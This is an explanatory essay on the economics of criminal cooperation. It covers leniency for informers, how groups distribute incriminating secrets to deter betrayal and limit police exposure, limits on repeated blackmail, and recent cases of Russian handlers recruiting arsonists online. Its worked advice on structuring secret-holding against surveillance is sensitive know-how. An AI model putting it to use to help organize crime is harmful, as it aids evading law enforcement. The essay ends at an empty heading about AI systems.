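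A thief who informs on a fence for cheating him can deter later fences from doing the same only if they find out what he did and why. An anonymous tip protects him from revenge but does nothing for his reputation. If he informs openly, other criminals may decide that he talks to the police, and they may not believe that he was cheated.

A known temper may be more useful. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, point out that if one partner would clearly enjoy revenge enough to take it even when it hurts him too, a one-off deal can work as long as he delivers first. The other could then cheat but is deterred by the threat of revenge. The first partner might retaliate out of real anger or to protect his reputation for future deals. Buccirossi and Spagnolo had violence in mind, but the same reasoning applies to informing.

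### Rewards for informing

The police can also change whether a partner gains by informing. Buccirossi and Spagnolo modeled a bribe in which both sides keep evidence of the deal to threaten each other. Judging these threats by subgame perfection, they found that without leniency, a cheated partner won't report the crime if he will pay the full fine himself, which is also the objection to Williamson.

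Suppose a businessman's project is worth 10 to him if an official illegally approves it, and the bribe is 4. Auditors find the evidence 20% of the time, and the law then fines each man 5 and confiscates whatever he gained. The businessman pays first. If the official pockets the bribe and does nothing, the businessman expects to lose 1 in fines if he keeps quiet and 5 if he informs. He will keep quiet, so the official can safely cheat him, and the deal never happens.

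Now suppose the law reduces the fine for an informer to 0.5. If the official doesn't deliver, informing then costs the businessman less than keeping quiet, so the official has to deliver. Once he has, the businessman won't inform, because he would lose a project worth 7 to him on average after allowing for the risk of an audit. The lower fine, which was meant to break up criminal partnerships, therefore makes this one possible.

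A large reward would instead undermine the deal. The official expects 2.2 from keeping his promise, so a reward of 3 would tempt him to report the businessman. The businessman could offer a bigger bribe to keep him loyal, but he can't afford one that competes with a reward of more than 4.6. Buccirossi and Spagnolo conclude that leniency doesn't help one-off crimes if it leaves informers no better off than keeping quiet and risking an audit, or if it pays at least one partner more than he could hope to gain from the crime.

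A modest reward can make threats credible in this example because the businessman loses his project if he informs after a successful deal, so he wants to inform only if the official has cheated him. The burglar who knows about the warehouse fire keeps his share of the burglary even if he reports the old fire, so any reward that makes it worth informing on a dishonest fence also makes it worth informing on an honest one. But if he and the fence expected to do another deal worth 2 more to each than staying out, he would turn down a net reward of 1 for reporting an honest partner and accept it for reporting a cheat he never meant to deal with again.

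In the cartel experiments, leniency mostly harmed the partnerships. In the 2015 study, letting the first to report go free made players try to form cartels 25.8 percentage points less often when the fine was 1,000 and the authority never found a cartel by itself. In the earlier paper, about 70% of players who undercut their partner under leniency also reported the cartel secretly, before the partner could see what they had done. They kept the profit and paid no fine unless the partner had secretly reported too. The official in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model can't keep his gain, because the law would confiscate his bribe. So whether leniency helps or harms criminal partners may depend largely on whether a cheat who reports first can keep what he took.

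When the first player to report a cartel also received the fine that the partner paid, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels they formed in the first period. Some seem to have formed a cartel only in order to report it.

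## Who holds whose secrets in a larger group

The experimental cartels had two members, so each could expose only the other. In a larger group, someone has to settle who will know what about whom, and each person who knows a secret could reveal it if arrested. La Torre's eight gunmen all saw one another take part in the same killing. If the police had an independent 10% chance of catching each man, and anyone they caught named the rest, each gunman's risk of arrest would be 57%. If the gunmen had worked in pairs and each man knew only about his partner, the risk would be 19%.

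In *How to Organize Crime* (2006), the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac asked how a group should distribute its members' secrets when spreading them strengthens cooperation but makes each arrest more damaging.

### Work, punishment and arrest

In the model, each member can give any other member information that could be used against him, such as evidence of a crime or an address. Baccara and Bar-Isaac mention a journalist covering British gangs who had to disclose where he and his close relatives lived.

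The members then play the same game round after round. Each decides whether to work for the group or shirk. Working costs the worker c and brings λ to every member, including himself. Since λ is less than c, shirking pays better in any single round, but the group as a whole gains from each member's work. In the same round, a holder can impose a cost of k on anyone whose secret he has. A second holder can't add to the punishment. If n members work, one member's payoff for the round is:

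λn - c (if he works) - k (if a holder punishes him) - L × (his risk of arrest)

L is what an arrest costs him. The police may catch him directly, or they may catch someone who holds his secret, and the model assumes that this always leads them to him as well. If Carl has told Ben his secret and Ben has told Abe his own, Abe's arrest exposes Ben, and Ben's exposes Carl. Baccara and Bar-Isaac call these three Carl's vulnerability set: Carl himself and everyone whose arrest would lead to him. He stays free only if the police miss all three, so if their separate chances of direct detection are αA, αB and αC, his risk is:

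1 - (1 - αA)(1 - αB)(1 - αC)

Suppose the group has four members, λ is 1 and c is 3. If all four work, each gets 1. A member who shirks while the others work gets 3, so he gains 2, as the fence did by cheating. The group can deter him with a plan in which, after a single lapse, everyone stops working and every holder punishes in every later round. Without secrets, this plan works only if members value the next round at least 67% as much as the current one. If holders can lower a member's payoff by 3 each round, 33% is enough. Secrets therefore help only between these two thresholds, since members below 33% will shirk anyway and those above 67% will work without secrets, which would only add to their risk.

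In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the holder of a secret loses nothing by punishing, so it avoids the problem of the betrayed burglar who would rather not bother to inform. The permanent punishment would be harder to sustain if the holder lost even a little in each round of it.

### Pairs or a hub

Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the trade-off with four people. The police catch Abe and Ben directly with probability 25% each, and Carl and Dan with probability b each, where b is at least 25%. An arrest lowers the group's payoff by 2. A member who has told someone his secret will work, which raises the group's payoff by 1, and telling a second person adds nothing.

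If Abe tells Ben his secret, the group loses only when the police catch Ben and would otherwise have missed Abe. This happens with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so the expected loss is 3/8, well below the 1 that Abe's work is worth. Ben should tell Abe his secret for the same reason.

Carl could exchange secrets with Dan, which exposes Carl if the police catch Dan. He could instead tell Abe, but Ben holds Abe's secret, so Carl would be exposed if the police caught either Abe or Ben. The chance that the police catch at least one of them is 1 - (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16. Carl should choose Dan if b is below 7/16 and Abe if it is above. Dan faces the same choice.

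| Chance of catching Carl or Dan directly | Group's gain from two pairs | Group's gain if Carl and Dan both tell Abe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| 44% (7/16) | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 60% | 2.29 | 2.55 |
| 80% | 2.61 | 2.90 |

The gains exclude arrests that would have happened without any sharing. Both arrangements do well when b is high, because someone the police would probably catch anyway loses little if his secret leads them to him.

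In the version that Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) published under the same title, an arrest seems to expose each linked member with some probability instead of always, according to the summary by Nasution and Elfida (2013) in *Terrorist Network*. Baccara and Bar-Isaac discussed this change as an extension in the 2006 paper and expected it to make hierarchies larger without altering the basic structures. In the example, if an arrest exposed each secret only half the time, the point at which Carl should switch to Abe would fall from 44% to 34%, because Ben's arrest would often fail to lead the police through Abe to Carl. The probability presumably depends on what the police can get out of a prisoner. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) examines how legal limits on interrogation affect the structure of terrorist groups.

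### Why secrets should go to the safest member

In a group of any size, a shared secret adds to the danger only when the police catch its holder and would otherwise have missed the person who revealed it. If only some members reveal their secrets, the least risky arrangement is for those most likely to be caught to tell the person least likely to be caught, who becomes the group's hub. Suppose the police have a 5% chance of catching one member and a 40% chance of catching another. If the riskier member tells the safer one, the added risk is 5% × 60% = 3%. If the safer member tells the riskier one, it is 40% × 95% = 38%.

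If everyone has to reveal a secret, the hub must tell someone too, and the best choice is the second-safest member. The arrest of either then exposes everyone who has told the hub. If each of the two has a 10% chance of arrest, the others face a 19% risk of being exposed. Two members who each have a 15% chance of arrest would do better to exchange secrets with each other, while two who each have a 30% chance should tell the hub. The best structure can be a mixture, in which the hub's arrest exposes the members most likely to be caught but not the pairs in the middle. If everyone is equally likely to be caught, the group should consist entirely of pairs, because one partner is less likely to be caught than at least one of two people at a hub.

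The advice about who should hold secrets seems sounder than the advice about who should give them. In the model, a holder can impose the same penalty k on anyone. But if he punishes by informing, the threat is weaker against someone the police would probably catch anyway, as with the fence's warehouse fire. A high chance of arrest reduces the risk of giving up a secret and the secret's deterrent effect in the same proportion, which cancels the advantage of choosing the riskiest members. The advantage remains if the holder would use violence, which requires only knowing where the member lives.

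A group can also choose the wrong holder for its secrets. *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?* (Henrik Sigstad, 2025) describes how the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, which paid $788 million in bribes across 12 countries, ran a bribery department with its own encrypted computer system. The records could ruin everyone involved, which helped people trust one another. Keeping them in one place was efficient only until investigators got access. The records then became evidence for the prosecution, and 77 executives made plea deals.

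### A hub who commits no crimes

The police often find people through the crimes they commit, as when they follow drug sales to a dealer. Baccara and Bar-Isaac therefore studied a second version of their model, in which a member's chance of arrest rises with how much he works for the group. Someone who does no work runs no risk of direct arrest, so he is the ideal person to hold secrets.

Suppose each of the four members has a 25% chance of arrest if he works and none if he doesn't. If Abe is the hub, doing nothing while Ben, Carl and Dan work and tell him their secrets, the group gains 3 from their work and expects to lose 1.5 to arrests. If the members instead swap secrets in two pairs, all four work and the group gains 4, but each member's risk rises to 7/16 (about 44%) and the group expects to lose 3.5. The group is therefore better off with the hub, which leaves it with 1.5 rather than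 0.5. Baccara and Bar-Isaac give these figures as 3 and 0.5, because they count the workers' own risk of arrest for the pairs but not for the hub.

A group with an idle hub loses one person's work, which matters less as the group grows. If each worker is worth 1 and has a 1% chance of an arrest that loses the group 2, a hub is better than pairs only when the group has more than about 50 members.

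### What keeps the hub honest

Abe, the hub, holds everyone's secrets and, in this version, nobody holds his. He has little opportunity to exploit this in the model. Each round he can choose whether to punish a member, but he can't demand money for not doing so. Punishing a loyal worker brings him nothing, and the others could respond by refusing to work in later rounds. He receives 3 a round from their work, so he has a reason not to provoke them.

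This restraint also depends on which equilibrium the group reaches. However the members distribute their secrets, there is always another equilibrium in which nobody works and every holder punishes in every round. No holder can gain by stopping, since punishing does not lower the holder's own payoff, and no one can gain by working alone. Baccara and Bar-Isaac exclude this outcome by assuming that the group settles on the equilibrium with the largest total payoff and distributes its secrets with that in mind.

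They argue that members reveal their secrets only once, in a controlled setting where it is easier to get people to behave efficiently, perhaps with side payments or an exchange of hostages. Members may also expect that nobody will ever cooperate if anyone refuses to reveal what the plan requires. This helps explain how the secrets reach the hub, but not why he would keep using them for the good of the group.

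Maximizing the total also ignores how it is divided. When Ben, Carl and Dan work for an idle Abe, each spends 3 on his work and gets 3 back. After the risk of arrest, each loses 0.5 a round on average, while Abe gets 3 for doing nothing. He could pay them enough to make joining worthwhile, but once he has their secrets, they have no way to punish him if he doesn't. A real boss could also charge them for his silence, so assuming the most efficient equilibrium is generous to hierarchies. It is less generous to pairs, since each partner can retaliate.

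### How the police should divide their effort

Baccara and Bar-Isaac also considered how police should divide their surveillance among members if they want as few as possible to work. Dividing it equally is best if that makes every exchange of secrets too dangerous. Otherwise, the best policy is to ignore one member completely and watch the rest equally.

Suppose a member loses 8 if arrested, and the police have the resources to divide a total arrest probability of 80% among the four members. If they give each member a 20% chance of arrest, telling a secret raises a member's expected loss by 8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.28. This is more than the 1 that a member's work is worth, so nobody tells a secret and nobody works. With half the resources, the police can give each member only a 10% chance of arrest, and telling a secret raises the expected loss by 0.72, so the members form two pairs and all four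 work.

With the smaller budget, the police could instead ignore Abe and give each of the others a 13.3% chance. Ben, Carl and Dan can then safely tell Abe their secrets, and they work. Abe could tell Ben his own secret, but then Ben's arrest would expose Abe and, through him, Carl and Dan. The added risk would leave the group about 2.9 worse off, so Abe tells nobody and doesn't work, which leaves three people working instead of four. If three aren't enough to keep each other working, the whole group stops. Ignoring two members would be a mistake for the police, because those two could safely hold each other's secrets and everyone else's.

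The policy reduces crime, but it also reduces arrests. The police would expect 0.76 arrests a round with two pairs but only 0.4 with Abe as the hub. The criminals are also better off in total, because they lose less to arrests. A police force that wanted to make more arrests or leave criminals worse off might reasonably prefer to watch everyone equally.

The policy is also hard to stick to. Once Abe holds everyone's secrets, the police would do best to focus entirely on him, since catching him would expose the others. Members who foresee this won't tell him anything. Baccara and Bar-Isaac concede that equal effort is the only policy the police would still want to follow after the group has formed. They justify assuming that the police stick to their original policy by saying that police budgets and policies are slow to change. Like the fence, the police would benefit from making a promise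 they will later want to break, in this case to leave a criminal alone.

Heavier sentences can also backfire, because they make a threat to inform more frightening. Suppose informing harms its victim as much as an arrest, and every member has a 10% chance of arrest. Raising the harm of an arrest from 3 to 8 would let the group form among people who value the next round only 18% as much as the current one, instead of 33%. If the harm rose above about 11, the added danger would outweigh the value of a member's work, and nobody would share secrets.

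The model assumes that a man who tells Abe his secret learns nothing that would help the police catch Abe, though he would know whom he had told. *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) centers on this kind of knowledge. In its model, two criminals choose between an equal partnership and a hierarchy in which a boss hires a soldier, and the law offers a lighter penalty to anyone who informs. If soldiers know a lot about their bosses, the best policy is a generous reduction aimed at hierarchies, even though it leads to more partnerships. If soldiers know little, a smaller reduction works better and eliminates partnerships instead. A hub is therefore safe only if he can hold other people's secrets without revealing much of his own.

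### Cells and mafias

Baccara and Bar-Isaac think their results fit what people know about terrorists and mafias. Preparing an attack can involve legal activities such as meetings and flying lessons, so the police have to choose whom to watch. If they watch everyone equally, the model predicts pairs. Mafias deal in drugs and run gambling, so the police can follow the crimes, and the model allows for a hub who commits no crimes.

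Real cells only roughly resemble the model's pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac cite Italian wartime partisans who knew one another in cells of two or three. Nasution and Elfida describe the group that carried out the Bali bombing as two teams whose members all had ties to one another, and a command team that visited both. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suspect that cells would be larger than pairs if several people holding a member's secret could together punish him more harshly than one could, but they didn't work this out.

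The evidence for an idle hub is weak. The paper cites a supposed "third level" of people above the Sicilian Mafia who know a great deal about it but commit no crimes, yet elsewhere calls that theory "less substantiated".

Battisti, Lavezzi and Musotto (2022), in *Organizing Crime*, come closer to testing the theory. They used 1,410 pieces of evidence from an arrest warrant to reconstruct the connections among 99 men whom police arrested around Palermo in December 2008, in an operation called Perseo. One key member had few connections, but a relative of his had many. Battisti and colleagues interpret this as a "cell-dominated hierarchy", a structure Baccara and Bar-Isaac had predicted. In the example, Abe and Ben form the dominant cell when Carl and Dan tell Abe their secrets.

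The data fit the theory, but they would also fit a boss who preferred to send a relative to meetings. They show who dealt with whom, but not who could have ruined whom, and usually not who approached whom. Since the study covers only men the police arrested, it can't show whether the hub was less likely than the others to be caught. An investigation of the 'Ndrangheta suggests a different pattern near the top. Battisti and colleagues found that two bosses were less likely than other pairs to be connected, whereas *Zero-inflated stochastic block modeling of efficiency-security tradeoffs in weighted criminal networks* (2024) concluded that the 'Ndrangheta needed stronger ties at the higher levels to coordinate its business.

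Baccara and Bar-Isaac also predicted that Mafia groups would become less centralized as the police got better at watching individuals. Arrests would then become more frequent, but each would reveal less. They noted that large, interconnected trials had become rarer since the Sicilian "maxi-trial" of the 1980s, but couldn't tell whether the Mafia or the judges had changed. Battisti and colleagues list 19 operations in the province of Palermo between 2005 and 2016. The median operation led to 37 arrests, compared with 474 for the maxi-trial, which seems to support the prediction. But the maxi-trial was exceptional, and three of the later operations still led to at least 90 arrests each.

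Other theories also predict cells and hubs. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes models that weigh the speed of communication against secrecy, without involving hostages. In these models, it is best for everyone to be in contact with everyone else when the risk of detection is low, but a single center or a set of cells can be best when the risk is higher. A hub therefore isn't evidence that the other members feared what the person at the center knew about them.

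Baccara and Bar-Isaac point out that because nobody can take back a secret, a group that grows one person at a time may end up with a structure that no one would have designed. Arrests also change a group's structure. *The Game is the Game* (2025) followed an Italian drug-trafficking network through the arrest of a key member in June 2009 and found changes in the others' positions that were "unlikely to be planned". Some became more cautious, while others took advantage of the new opportunities and became more central.

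## What happens when only one side is exposed

A hub who holds everyone's secrets can ruin the other members, but they cannot ruin him. People who commit crimes for an employer they barely know are often in the same position as those members, because the employer, or principal, has proof of what they did and they have no evidence against him. The recruit's secret can make his own promises credible, but not the principal's promises to him. The principal can refuse to pay him and can also keep demanding money for staying quiet.

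### What a recruit can lose

Suppose a stranger online hires a man to burn a van and promises to pay him afterwards. The man sends a video of the fire as proof. The stranger now has evidence that would bring the man a penalty of 4, and the man doesn't know the stranger's name.

The recruit is in the burglar's position in the trust game, because he has to rely on someone who acts after him. With the same payoffs as before, the recruit gets 4.5 if he turns the job down, and the principal gains 2 by keeping the fee. The film does not offset that gain, because the principal has given no hostage of his own.

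The principal can also demand up to 4 for not sending the film to the police.

| What the principal does | Recruit's payoff | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and leaves him alone | 6.5 | 2 better |
| Pays, then extorts 4 | 2.5 | 2 worse |
| Doesn't pay, but leaves him alone | -1 | 5.5 worse |
| Doesn't pay, then extorts 4 | -5 | 9.5 worse |

If some principals are entirely honest and the rest both cheat and extort, the recruit should take the job only if he thinks at least 83% are honest. The threshold was 73% for the burglar, who had given nothing away.

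A recruit who is sure of his fee but expects the principal to extort 4 from him later needs more than 2 extra to make the job worthwhile. Promising him the extra may not help, because owing 2 more raises the principal's gain from cheating from 2 to 4 and makes the promise harder to believe. The extra fee solves the problem only if the principal pays it in advance.

Extortion also weakens the principal's hold over the recruit. Suppose the principal pays in advance and already has evidence of an older crime. If the recruit takes the money and does nothing, he gets 8.5 less the penalty of 4, or 4.5. He gets 6.5 if he does the job, so he does it. But if he expects to lose 4 to extortion even after doing the job, doing it leaves him only 2.5, and he will keep the money without doing the job. With these payoffs, a principal can extort up to 2 from a recruit who expects it. If the recruit expects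 to lose more than that, he will refuse the job or cheat.

### How much the holder can keep demanding

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modeled a holder of a secret who cannot commit to carrying out his threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to dropping it if the victim pays. Suppose he would gain a little by informing, perhaps because the police offer a reward. If both know which month is the last in which the secret can do harm, he will inform at the end of that month whether or not the victim has paid, so the victim won't pay. The month before, he has no later payment to wait for, so he will inform then instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The victim therefore pays nothing and the holder informs at once.

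If the payments have no known end date, the victim may pay month after month, and the holder stays quiet because he expects the next payment. An offer to go away forever for one large sum is therefore less reliable than it sounds, because a holder who meant to stop asking would gain nothing by staying quiet.

The University of Helsinki's lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) give the limit on such payments. Let d be the weight that the recruit gives to the next period compared with the present one. If he pays p in every period, his total cost is p + dp + d²p + …, which equals p / (1 - d). If he refuses, he bears the penalty of 4 once. He will therefore keep paying only if p is at most 4(1 - d).

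| Weight on the next period (d) | Most the recruit will pay each period | Value of the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 |

If the principal asks for more than this, a recruit who looks ahead does better to refuse or to go to the police himself. A recruit who always believes the current demand is the last would give in to any demand up to 4, and after three demands of that size he would have lost 12 to avoid a penalty of 4.

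The most the recruit will pay falls if silence is worth less to him. If the police have a 50% chance of finding out anyway, silence saves him 2 on average, and with d at 0.9 he will pay at most 0.2 a period. If confessing would reduce his penalty to 1.5, he will pay at most 0.15 a period.

The holder also needs a minimum payment to stay silent. Suppose he could collect a reward of 1 by informing, and d is again 0.9. In the Helsinki slides, his minimum is 0.1 a period, which makes the whole series of payments worth 1 to him. But he could take today's payment and then inform anyway, so the later payments alone must be worth at least 1, which requires about 0.11 a period. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025), a model of blackmail over time, includes a similar "blackmail premium", which compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

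### Whether the recruit should believe the threat

The doubt about whether a betrayed partner would inform applies to extortion too. According to Shavell and Spier, and also the Helsinki slides, someone who holds incriminating information but would lose by informing can't extort anything.

A principal and his recruit are both guilty of burning the van, but if the law can't reach the principal, only the recruit can go to prison for it. The principal can then send the film to the police from an anonymous account and lose almost nothing. If he employs many people, he may even gain by ruining one who refuses to pay, as long as the others hear about it.

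Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes a game in which a victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and a threatener chooses whether to accept that choice or punish it. The threatener can make a punishment that would also hurt him plausible by binding himself irrevocably or by putting up something he will forfeit if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, or seem irrational, which is easiest for people who are irrational.

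A small demand can succeed even if the recruit thinks the principal is probably bluffing. If the principal demands 1 and the penalty for exposure is 4, the recruit should pay if he thinks refusing would raise the chance of exposure by more than 25 percentage points.

Tim Harford's *The art of blackmail* (Slate, 2013) retells a 1958 bank robbery in which an elderly woman put a glass of colorless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note threatening to throw acid. She had nothing to gain by throwing it, but the teller handed over the money. When police arrested her during a later robbery, the glass held tap water. A recruit would have more reason than the teller to test such a threat, because he would be paying with his own money rather than the bank's.

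Harford also reports an argument by the American judge Richard Posner that helps explain why criminals make good blackmail targets. An innocent victim can threaten to report the blackmailer, who then risks a longer sentence if he reveals the secret, but a victim who is himself a criminal can't easily make that threat. The recruit who burned the van also can't use it because reporting a principal abroad would probably lead to nothing.

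### Why people still accept the risk

Groups that make newcomers confess to a crime or commit one usually reveal nothing in return. Gambetta and Przepiorka call this the asymmetric form of sharing secrets, and note that it carries high risks and so requires high payoffs. The payoff may come later, through promotion. A recruit who has a 20% chance of promotion to a position worth 12 more to him gains 2.4 on average, enough to cover the premium of 2. Promotion may also let him hold other people's secrets. But he has to trust the organization to keep its promise, and the people who decide whether to promote him can also ruin him.

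Others accept because their alternatives are worse. A man whose alternatives are worth only 2 instead of 4.5 will take a job that leaves him with 2.5, even if he foresees the extortion exactly.

Some recruits misjudge the danger. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, identified more than 800 Ukrainians whom Russia had recruited over two years, including 240 minors, some as young as 11, according to the Saudi Gazette. A senior Ukrainian police officer said recruiters deliberately looked for vulnerable people. *The young agents of Russia*, an article about the trials of Ukrainian teenagers, reports that recruiters commonly offer easy money on Telegram and assign innocent tasks before serious ones.

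People who look ahead protect themselves by risking less. Choi and Thum (2004), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, modeled corrupt officials who demand more money once an entrepreneur has made an investment he can't recover. Entrepreneurs who expect this choose a less efficient technology with lower sunk costs, so they have less to lose if they leave. An experienced criminal might similarly accept only minor jobs from a stranger, because evidence of a minor crime gives the stranger little to threaten him with. Strangers who want serious crimes committed would then have to rely on people who don't look ahead, which may be one reason they approach children.

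The principal may also have good reason to deal honestly. If he wants more work from the recruit, cheating could cost him the 2 he gains from each later deal. If he can cheat only by keeping the fee, he will pay it as long as he gives the next deal at least half the weight of the present one. If he can also extort 4, he gains 6 by cheating, and he will deal honestly only if that weight is at least 75%.

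This assumes that a cheated recruit will walk away, but the evidence may prevent him from leaving. Working without pay leaves him 5.5 worse off than staying out, so he would accept a penalty of 4 rather than do another unpaid job, but he would work to avoid a penalty of 20. A principal who holds evidence of a serious crime can therefore cheat his recruit and still keep him. He might worry more about his reputation with new recruits, but if he is a stranger using a false name, he can change the name.

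In *Organizing Crime* (not the later study of Palermo with the same title), Peter Leeson and Douglas Rogers explain why the members of some criminal groups put themselves under a boss who can punish them but whom they can't punish. If a criminal trade is easy to enter, rivals drive down everyone's profits, so the existing criminals want to agree on limits and keep newcomers out. They can enforce such an agreement with violence, but if every member has the right to use it, one mistaken punishment can start a war. They therefore leave the violence to one man.

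A boss may use his power to enrich himself at the members' expense. Leeson and Rogers call this self-dealing, which the law limits in lawful companies but cannot prevent a criminal boss from doing. Members should therefore accept a boss only if he earns them more than he is likely to take. Suppose each member would earn 4.5 under competition and 8 with a boss. Members would be better off with the boss if he took less than 3.5 from each of them. In a trade that is hard to enter, where each could earn 7 without a boss and 8 with one, he would have to take less than 1.

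Leeson and Rogers compared the Sicilian Mafia with eighteenth-century Caribbean pirates. In Sicily, anyone with a gun could offer protection. The Mafia had strict hierarchies, and ordinary members could reach the boss only through an intermediary, which made it harder for them to threaten him. Piracy needed an armed ship and a crew that averaged 80 men, so pirates faced fewer potential competitors. They elected their captains and could vote them out, and a captain had special authority only in battle. A separate elected officer divided the loot. When mafiosi moved into heroin in the 1970s, which required laboratories and skilled chemists, they began to act more independently of their bosses.

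The two groups fit the theory, but they differed in other ways too. A pirate captain lived among dozens of armed men who could easily have turned on him, however much competition he faced. Leeson and Rogers also acknowledge that police pressure may have helped weaken the Mafia's central bodies. In their account, the bosses' power comes from violence, not from evidence of guilt, but the bargain is similar in that people may accept one-sided exposure if the person with power over them also brings them enough money.

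### Recruits in prison, handlers abroad

A boss who lives in the same city as his accomplices risks arrest too. A ransomware gang's leader in a country that won't extradite him has little to fear from an accomplice abroad, and an intelligence officer running saboteurs in another country has even less. Court cases from 2025 and 2026 show what happened to some of the people who worked for bosses like these.

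In June 2026 a British court sent two men to prison for setting fire to a car and two homes linked to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, over three nights in May 2025. Roman Lavrynovych, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, was sentenced to seven years, and Stanislav Carpiuc, a 27-year-old Romanian, was sentenced to two. They had acted for a Russian-speaking Telegram user who went by El Money. Carpiuc was supposed to arrange the payment and find someone to film the fires, but Burrows (2026), in *2 men sentenced to prison for arson on property*, reports that the payment never came. Prosecutors didn't charge El Money, whose identity remains unknown.

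El Money may not have planned to cheat. Burrows's earlier article, *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, describes a handler who wanted publicity, was willing to pay for it and was unhappy with the results. One video lasted a few seconds, and another was mostly the sound of striking matches. But someone who alone decides whether the work was good enough can always find a reason not to pay, and the recruits had no way to appeal.

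Police recovered more than 320 messages between Lavrynovych and El Money, according to Inside Telecom's *Telegram Under Fire Over Alleged Russia-Linked Recruitment in Starmer Arson Case*. The messages were plenty of evidence of the principal's part in the crime, but they led only to a nickname. The police commander who first oversaw the investigation said the plot fitted the pattern of Russian state-backed sabotage, but proving Moscow's involvement in court is difficult. When the Associated Press asked President Vladimir Putin about Russia's alleged covert war in Europe, he replied by asking what anyone had proved.

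In Ukraine, people recruited by Russian intelligence have given their handlers evidence against themselves. An unemployed man in Dnipro who had been looking for easy money on Telegram set fire to a railway relay cabinet, filmed it and reported to Russian intelligence. A court sentenced him to 15 years and confiscated his property, according to the SSU. Another man filmed a fire in railway equipment in Kyiv to report to his handler. The SSU arrested him during this first attack and seized his phone, which contained evidence of his work for Russia. He also received 15 years.

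Handlers asked for the films as proof that the recruits had done the work, and El Money also wanted something to publicize. The films may also have served as hostages, but in some cases the handler had no time to use them as a threat. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office describes a man who set fire to the doors of apartments where soldiers' families lived and then, in January 2025, burned a mobile phone station near Lutsk. He recorded this attack too, but the police arrested him the same day, so the handler could no longer use the recording to threaten him.

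A case from the Kyiv region comes closer to the danger the theory describes. A 25-year-old unemployed man first set fire to a railway relay cabinet as a test. His handler then gave him instructions for making a bomb to attack an army recruitment office, and the SSU arrested him in May 2025 while he was preparing it. He received a 15-year sentence. According to Razomua.media, the tasks became increasingly serious and gave him no opportunity to back out.

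When threats of exposure push a recruit into a series of crimes, his position gets worse with each one. If the first crime carries a penalty of 4, the threat can push him into a second whose effort and danger are as bad for him as a penalty of up to 4. If the second carries a penalty of 20, the same threat can push him into something far worse. A recruit who foresaw this would consider the later crimes when deciding whether to commit the first. Confessing does him the least harm right after the first crime, before he faces penalties for the later ones.

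The recruits who talked did so after the police had already caught them. A retired foreign military instructor in Ukraine had passed information to a handler from Russia's security service, the FSB, and was planning attacks for him when Ukraine's security service, the SSU, arrested him. According to the SSU, the court took his cooperation into account and sentenced him to eight and a half years. The arsonists got 15 years, but their cases involved sabotage or treason, while he was convicted of disclosing military information, so his cooperation can't explain the whole difference.

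Some distant principals do pay. Crissy (2026) reports in *Iran's Israeli spy network* that Israeli authorities have arrested dozens of people since September 2024 on suspicion of working with Iranian agents. Prosecutors have charged one of them, Nissan Aviv, and say he received cryptocurrency for information about missile strikes, sirens and the public mood during the war. Cohen (2026) adds in *Israeli charged with spying for Iran after sending missile and siren updates* that Aviv admitted acting for the money, though no court has convicted him yet. A handler who wants regular reports has a reason to keep paying for them, while one who wants a few fires may not. However, El Money had been in touch with Lavrynovych for eight months before the fires, so that relationship wasn't a one-off either.

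These cases are good evidence that a principal abroad can go free while his recruits are left unpaid and in prison, but they are weaker evidence about extortion. A recruit who pays a blackmailer for years does so to keep the police from finding out, and when the police caught recruits at their first fire, the handlers had had little time to demand anything. Most of the Ukrainian information also comes from a security service that wants to discourage people from working for Russia and so has reason to publicize recruits who end up in prison.

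### What would restore the balance

Payment in advance protects the recruit from a principal who won't pay. It also suits a principal who already holds evidence against the recruit, because the evidence gives the recruit a reason to do the job after receiving the money. But a newcomer hasn't given the principal any evidence, so the principal will want to see the work first. Newcomers are therefore the recruits most likely to go unpaid. Payment in advance doesn't prevent extortion, although a big enough fee can make up for it.

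A third party could hold a deposit from the principal. A deposit worth just over 2 to him would be enough to make him pay the fee. To stop him from extorting money as well, it would have to be worth more than 6, and the third party would have to keep it as long as the crime remained punishable. The recruit could also falsely claim that the principal had extorted money from him, so the third party would have to judge the claim. In the London case, a go-between named Carpiuc was supposed to arrange the payment, but a go-between who doesn't hold the money can't guarantee it.

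The recruit could instead gather evidence against the principal, which would make the exposure mutual. This might work against a local boss, whom the police can arrest. His expected punishment would have to exceed the 6 he could gain by cheating and extorting, and he would have to believe that the recruit would inform on him even at the risk of going to prison too. If the chance of punishment is only 5%, as it might be for a handler abroad, the penalty would have to exceed 120.

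Records can still embarrass someone whom no court can punish. A POLITICO investigation drew on messages and recorded calls from 2023 to 2025 between a Russian informant called Ivan and his handlers, who alternated between friendliness and threats to make him spy on an opposition group. It is unclear whether the handlers relied on a guilty secret to control Ivan, since the Russian state can imprison people without one. His recordings publicly exposed the handlers' methods and may have made their work harder, but their government was unlikely to prosecute them.

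Governments can also reduce the principal's hold without reaching him, by giving more lenient treatment to recruits who come forward. If a recruit would lose 1.5 by confessing instead of 4, nobody could extort more than 1.5 from him. But leniency would make the work less risky. A recruit who was sure of his fee and expected to lose 1.5 to extortion would end up with 5, more than the 4.5 he would get by staying out, so some cautious people who would have refused might accept. Governments could limit this by reserving the lightest treatment for people who confess after their first task, when they have done the least harm, although a recruit may not yet realize how much trouble he is in.

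## An AI system as the partner that cannot be prosecuted

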